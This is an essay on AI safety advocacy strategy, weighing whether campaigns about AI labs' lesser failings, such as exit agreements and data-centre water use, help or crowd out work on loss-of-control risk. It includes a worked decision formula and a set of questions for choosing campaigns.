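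Concern about jobs was already rising before Coxon spoke. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported on 15 September that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Coxon resigned near the end of that year, so the figure cannot show whether the extinction story later increased or reduced the worry.

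Some coverage of extinction risk also mentioned other complaints about AI. Axios ended its article on the panic by noting that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. This overlap is consistent with Scott Alexander's view that worries about the same industry reinforce each other.

The surge is better evidence on the question that matters most to safety advocates, which is whether publicity for lesser failings leaves less attention for loss of control. By September 2026 the public had heard a great deal about exit contracts, chatbots and children, and data centres. Coxon's warning still reached far more people than similar warnings had in 2023 and 2024, when there had been much less of that publicity. It should have struggled to spread if those stories had exhausted people's interest in what AI labs do wrong.

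This makes strong and lasting crowding out unlikely, but one success does not rule out a smaller effect. Some earlier warnings, perhaps including Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026, might have spread further if reporters had been less busy with other AI stories.

The row over exit agreements may even have helped draw attention to AI risk in September. Coxon could criticise both of his former employers by name, which OpenAI's old terms would have discouraged, and the row had made Kokotajlo widely known.

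## Competing strategies and a method for choosing

Safety advocates who agree that loss of control is the most serious issue still disagree about whether to campaign on anything else. Most of the disagreement is about how people will react, so better evidence could settle much of it. Until that evidence exists, an advocate can work out what would have to be true for a campaign on a secondary failing to be worthwhile.

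### Talk about extinction directly

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current plan, recalls in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that the group used to run short campaigns on subjects such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people). ControlAI now briefs legislators about extinction and asks them to support binding rules.

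Alfour thinks that most politicians have never heard the warning, rather than having heard and rejected it. He says that getting their attention and finding something useful for them to do are hard, but persuading them is easy because people already want to stay alive. According to *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, about 48 per cent of the British politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign its statement. By contrast, policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not cope with talk of superintelligence and that it should stick to current issues.

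Other advocates who meet officials think policymakers worry about the wrong AI risks. They see governments working on bias and deepfakes while hardly anyone mentions superintelligence. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI in 2026, about 7 per cent raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent described the danger as existential. Advocates are partly responsible. About ten groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation.

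The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was among the first to warn about superintelligence, has a more demanding aim. MIRI (2024) wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and believed that nothing less would save humanity. It feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law until it no longer worked. If MIRI is right, winning a modest safety law through a popular side issue achieves almost nothing. An advocate who thinks audits or a slower pace would reduce the danger has much more reason to bargain.

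ControlAI's results are impressive for its size. It collected about 94 signatures a year, roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, a small group that promotes a climate and nature bill. This comparison comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, a connection they acknowledge. In March 2026, MPs also tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency.

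But signing is easy for a politician. A commenter on Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories at the time. He looked up five of the 35 and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes and data centres. The statement mentions extinction, but its only demand is binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to the ban that ControlAI wants. By comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign took three and a half years and ended with Britain's Climate Change Act.

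These replies weaken the claim that ControlAI has found the best method, but they give no reason to believe the experts' prediction that politicians would refuse to listen.

### Join people who are angry about other harms

The opposite strategy starts with problems that already bother people. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising the public around everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and using the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover catastrophic risks.

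Some experimental evidence supports this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index is probably relative, since the top item scores exactly 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that only 14 per cent of people would act. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to draw large protests with a message about extinction. It matters less to ControlAI, which needs the support of a few hundred legislators rather than a crowd.

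The same essay offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm content on social media. Her father's campaign was about children at first, but the law that followed gave a regulator broad powers over platforms, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. A narrow complaint helped produce a law that could be expanded, though it has expanded to cover other harmful content, not loss of control.

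A broad movement could also include people who reject the extinction argument. One commenter on the essay would not join a campaign only about extinction, because he thought the arguments for extinction were wrong, but would join one about harms already visible. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack in spring 2026, argues that the movement needs ordinary supporters. The alleged attacker had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the violence. The article suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable when a small technical community raised the alarm.

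Critics reply that the people who start a movement cannot choose what it demands. Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that safety advocates were "summoning spirits" they could not control. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that AI's opponents disagree about what the threat is. Some fear extinction, while others dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype.

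A movement could also win disputes that matter little to AI companies. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) warns that the companies may be counting on protests against data centres to keep their opponents busy. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year, but the market for business software alone is about twice as large. A company pursuing markets of that size can lose many planning disputes without much harm to its business. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they are counting on this distraction, but they could benefit from it even if they never planned it.

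This is a good argument against treating campaigns against data centres as a substitute for work on AI policy. It is a weaker argument against welcoming residents who oppose the centres, since most of them were not working on AI policy before. Leicht's worry is also now partly moot, because a popular movement against AI already exists. Safety advocates can still decide how much of their own money and reputation to put into it.

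### Track promises and missing reports

Watchdogs such as The Midas Project, which follows changes to labs' safety policies, check whether the companies do what they said they would. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored labs on their measures against extreme risks.

The big practical advantage of this work is that a reader does not need to believe in superintelligence to see that a report is late, and a lab cannot easily dispute a standard it wrote. Few people have an incentive to do the work, because many of those who understand the labs best hope to be employed or funded by people close to the labs. Stein-Perlman preferred to call it evaluation rather than criticism, since a useful record also includes what a lab does well.

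However, whether a lab keeps its promises is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A lab that promises little has few promises to break, and a lab could keep every promise and still build something nobody can control. SaferAI, a group that rates labs' risk management, gave its highest overall score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. It calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across all the labs would still score only 59 per cent. Holding every lab to the industry's best existing standards would therefore leave a large gap in risk management.

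Trackers can partly address this by rating what a lab has promised as well as whether it kept its promises. A lab with no pause commitment would then rank below one that had weakened its commitment. The records also become more useful when legislators want them. New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating frontier developers, and the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, adds annual audits by independent third parties. Anyone with a careful list of past failures can tell those auditors where to look.

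### Go easier on the most open lab

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the researcher Andrew Critch argued that critics were concentrating on OpenAI because its products and public statements gave them so much to attack. He thought this would teach OpenAI and later companies to say less, and leave the world less aware of the danger. This was an early version of the disclosure-penalty argument.

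Critch objected to criticism that people chose because it was easy, but he was not asking for leniency towards the whole industry. He wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large AI models because he considered its releases reckless. He also thought that safety advocates' rudeness had made the AI researcher Yann LeCun's public arguments about AI risk worse, and feared it would have the same effect on the heads of the labs.

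Information that came out a year later complicates this view. Critch had praised OpenAI for behaving as its public statements suggested it would, but in May 2023 nobody outside the company knew that its exit agreements barred former staff from criticising it. A company can be open about its products and opinions while hiding what its employees think. Outsiders deciding which lab deserves gentler treatment have to rely mostly on what the labs choose to show them.

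Critch's point is still a reason for advocates to look harder for failings a lab has hidden, which takes more work than picking out the worst paragraph in a safety report.

Critch also wanted people worried about extinction to treat bias, unfairness and unemployment as part of the same problem, because a society falling apart will find it harder to cooperate against larger dangers. He therefore supported a broad coalition, but opposed the criticism it could most easily make.

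### The opposite ranking

The AI Now Institute thinks the extinction warnings are themselves the distraction. *The AGI Mythology*, which it published in 2025, argues that these warnings help the industry by making its products look all-powerful, encourage the idea of an arms race with China, reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, and let governments put off dealing with the harm present systems do.

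*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In the 1950s, the tobacco industry responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies instead overwhelm the public with talk of risks that might arise in the future.

Some of this is persuasive. Investors who hear that AI could be powerful enough to end civilisation can conclude that it is worth owning, and the founders of several labs cited the danger as a reason to start them. But if extinction warnings were the industry's best defence against regulation, its political allies should have welcomed Jacob Coxon's warning, and many of them attacked it.

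AI Now also relied on doubts about the technology, citing an early 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). The survey was done before AI systems solved problems such as Navier–Stokes, so it is weak evidence about what to expect now.

AI Now could be wrong about extinction and still be right that governments neglect present harms. The two rankings also overlap more than one would expect from the argument. The AI Now Institute page reporting Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of Anthropic gives fraud, attempts to write malware and the theft of Mexican government data as examples of Claude's misuse. An advocate worried about catastrophic misuse would put those on the list too.

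### Is the argument really about status?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that claims about distraction are mostly about whom the public should respect, rather than about attention. Like Scott Alexander, he finds it odd to suppose that related complaints must compete. On his account, acting on extinction risk implies that people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, were right and that critics such as Timnit Gebru were wrong. Whichever side is seen as right then gets more of a hearing on everything else it believes.

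Byrnes draws a comparison with American drug policy. The claim that wars against drug cartels distract from treating addiction sounds natural because supporters of the two approaches are usually political opponents. It would sound strange to say that police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same people complain about both.

A commenter replied that this makes the critics seem less rational than they are. Someone who thinks the extinction argument is nonsense hears it roughly as a police reformer would hear claims that demons had possessed the police. The reformer would have good reason to object even without any rivalry, because the demon theory is false and could discredit reform.

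Each explanation probably applies to some people, and the two call for different responses. Evidence about news coverage won't persuade someone who thinks extinction is absurd, but an argument about extinction might. If the problem is status, advocates can stop making it worse. Byrnes advises them never to say that society should work on extinction risk *instead of* present harms. They could also credit people outside their circle, for example by citing Gebru's audit work when they ask for independent testing.

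### Comparing two campaigns

Much of the disagreement over these strategies is about a few quantities. ControlAI thinks a direct campaign works well, coalition builders think smaller campaigns help the larger one, and Critch thought some smaller campaigns hurt it. Writing the quantities down makes it easier to see which disagreement matters.

Suppose an advocacy group can spend a year either on a secondary failing or on its main reform, such as a law that lets regulators stop dangerous training. The following letters describe the choice:

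- p is the chance that the secondary campaign gets the failing fixed when it would not have been otherwise.
- v is the value of fixing it.
- V is the value of the main reform.
- d is the change that the secondary campaign causes in the main reform's chance of success. It is positive if spillover is larger and negative if crowding out is larger.
- q is the increase in the main reform's chance if the group spends the year campaigning for it directly.

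Compared with doing nothing, the secondary campaign is worth pv + dV and the direct campaign is worth qV. The loss of the group's own time must not be included in d, because the comparison with qV already accounts for it.

This example uses p = 0.4, v = 5, V = 100 and q = 0.03. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. With these values, the main reform is worth twenty times as much as fixing the failing, and a year of direct work raises the reform's chance of success by three percentage points, so the direct campaign is worth 0.03 × 100 = 3.

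| d | Value of the secondary campaign | Compared with the direct campaign, worth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.03 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Worse than doing nothing |
| −0.02 | 2 − 2 = 0 | No better than doing nothing |
| 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Worse |
| +0.01 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Equal |
| +0.03 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Better |

With d at zero, the secondary campaign takes no attention from the main reform but still scores lower than the alternative, 2 to 3. Showing that a campaign causes no crowding out therefore does not show that it is a good use of a year. To match the alternative, the campaign has to raise the reform's chance by one percentage point. It does net harm only if it lowers that chance by more than two points.

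In general, the secondary campaign is the better choice when d is greater than q − pv/V. The last term shrinks as V grows. If the main reform were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the secondary campaign would need a d of 0.028 to break even, which is almost as large as q, and a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the reform's chance would make the campaign harmful. Someone who thinks human survival depends on the reform should therefore choose almost entirely by comparing d with q. Someone who gives the two problems similar weight should pay much more attention to whether the secondary campaign will succeed. Khlaaf could use the same formula with present harms in place of the main reform.

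The value of q depends heavily on whose time the campaign uses. A resident who would never have campaigned about loss of control has a q of zero, so opposing the data centre next door does not harm the main reform unless d is negative. q should also be small for a small campaign. If publicising a failing takes a tenth of a year, q is what that tenth of a year would have done for the main reform, perhaps 0.003. The secondary campaign would then score higher, at 2 against 0.3, provided that so little work still gave it a 40 per cent chance of success.

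Estimating d is the hardest part. No study has measured it for a lab's failings, and the surveys and experiments could easily have missed an effect of one percentage point. An advocate can average the possible values of d. If d is equally likely to be −0.01 or +0.03, the average is +0.01 and the campaign just breaks even. But the advocate should not trust a decision that changes when d moves by half a percentage point. It is then better to choose on other grounds, or to run a small version of the campaign first and see who takes up the issue.

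### Questions for estimating d

Five questions can help an advocate judge whether d is likely to be positive. They come from the experiments, company studies and campaigns above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Is the claim accurate? A false claim gives opponents something to use against every later warning, as Greenpeace's estimate of the oil in the Brent Spar did. Masley thinks the data-centre backlash could get more people to think seriously about AI, but that safety advocates should not promote the bad statistics behind much of it. If the accurate version of a claim is too dull to publicise, the failing is probably the wrong choice.

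2. Does the failing have the same cause as the larger issue? Rushed safety testing does, because competition between labs drives both, but the campaign has to explain the connection.

3. Can the lab settle the complaint cheaply? If so, p is higher, but the public may think the problem is over. A cheap concession is most useful when it makes the next campaign easier, for example by letting staff speak. Otherwise the group should have its next demand ready on the day the lab gives in.

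4. Will the campaign leave a rule behind? A rule can outlast the attention that produced it, and is worth more to the main reform if legislators could extend it. State laws on frontier AI now require developers to publish safety information, but according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, none yet requires an independent evaluation before a model's release. A campaign about late reports could ask for that.

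5. Does the campaign punish candour? It does if a lab that had hidden the same facts would have escaped criticism. The campaign then needs a separate demand about concealment.

Advocates should not add the answers up into a score. An inaccurate claim is a reason to drop or correct a campaign, however well it does on the other four questions, while a campaign that does not result in a rule may still be worth a week's work.

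### Two failings compared

OpenAI's exit agreements and the water that data centres use are both secondary failings for most safety advocates, but the questions separate them clearly.

| Question | OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 | Data-centre water use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the claim accurate? | Yes, documents supported it | Sometimes for a particular town; popular figures for each chatbot answer are often far too high |
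| Does it have the same cause as the larger issue? | Partly, because the secrecy could hide dangers | Weakly, because a lab can save water and race just as fast |
| Can the lab settle it cheaply? | Yes, by releasing people from the terms | Often, with air cooling that uses more electricity |
| Will it leave a rule behind? | Possibly, and California later protected some staff | Mostly local permits and restrictions |
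| Does it punish candour? | No, it punishes concealment | It can, if critics mainly attack companies that publish figures |

In these illustrative examples, V is still 100 and q is still 0.03. If a campaign on the exit agreements has p = 0.8 and v = 2, then pv is 1.6, and the campaign beats the direct one if d is above 0.014. If a national campaign on water has p = 0.4 and v = 1, then pv is 0.4, and d must be above 0.026. The water campaign would therefore have to help the main reform almost as much as working on the reform directly.

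The answers in the table make the lower requirement plausible for the exit agreements. Researchers who had just left OpenAI were among the people best placed to warn about loss of control, and the agreements directly hindered them from speaking. It is hard to think of a similar reason why complaints about water would help a law on dangerous training. The exit agreements also took days of publicity rather than a year, so the real requirement was probably much lower.

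This comparison benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have known in May 2024 what the former staff would do later. But an advocate could have known that OpenAI was losing safety researchers and that at least one had refused to sign. Those facts would have been enough to answer the second question, though not to assign a value to d.

Safety advocates need not oppose the residents who campaign about water, even though the issue scores poorly, since their q is zero. Advocates can also choose a better complaint within the same subject. When a city goes to court to hide how much water a company uses, the failing is secrecy, and demanding that companies disclose what their facilities consume would do better on most of the questions than demanding that they use less water.

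### When honesty matters more than strategy

Some people will object to deciding strategically which failings to publicize. They may think that if an advocate knows a lab has done something wrong, the public has a right to hear about it, whether or not that helps the advocate's cause. A watchdog that stays quiet for strategic reasons is also acting uncomfortably like a lab that hides an incident to protect its reputation.

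The objection is partly right. Every advocate leaves most failings alone because there are too many to campaign on, and nobody considers this dishonest. But declining to campaign on a failing is different from concealing it. An advocate who uses the formula to decide which failing to spend a year on can still list the others publicly, answer truthfully when a reporter asks about them, and pass the evidence to somebody who will use it. These steps take very little time, so q is close to zero and the advocate has almost no strategic reason to withhold the facts.

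In some cases the duty to report is stronger. An employee who alone knows about a skipped safety test cannot assume that somebody else will report it, and neither can an advocate who learns that a chatbot is endangering particular children. A watchdog that presents its record as complete must include the failings of every lab, even the one it likes best, because omitting them would make the rest of the record misleading. Critch's advice can justify giving an open lab's mistakes less publicity, but not leaving them out of such a record.

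Honesty also applies to an advocate's motives. In the comments on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Oliver Habryka called ControlAI's old deepfakes campaign misleading, and guessed that the group had run it mainly to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said that a longer report set out the arguments. Whoever is right, advocates who campaign on a harm they don't consider very important risk raising this suspicion. Alfour himself thinks it is dishonest for people who believe in extinction risk to work in AI policy without making that belief clear.

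That standard would still allow campaigns on secondary failings. A group can say that it cares most about loss of control, that it also thinks gagging staff is wrong, and that it sees a connection between the two. It would lose some supporters who dislike its main concern, but it would not have to worry about them finding out later. The campaign also needs to explain the connection anyway if it is going to help the main reform.

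The greater danger is that advocates will use the formula to justify what they already wanted to do. Because nobody can measure d, a group that takes money from Anthropic could easily persuade itself that criticising Anthropic would crowd out something more important. It would help to write down the estimates before choosing a target and to have someone with no connection to the lab check them. If the group would be embarrassed to publish its reason for not reporting a failing, it should probably report it.
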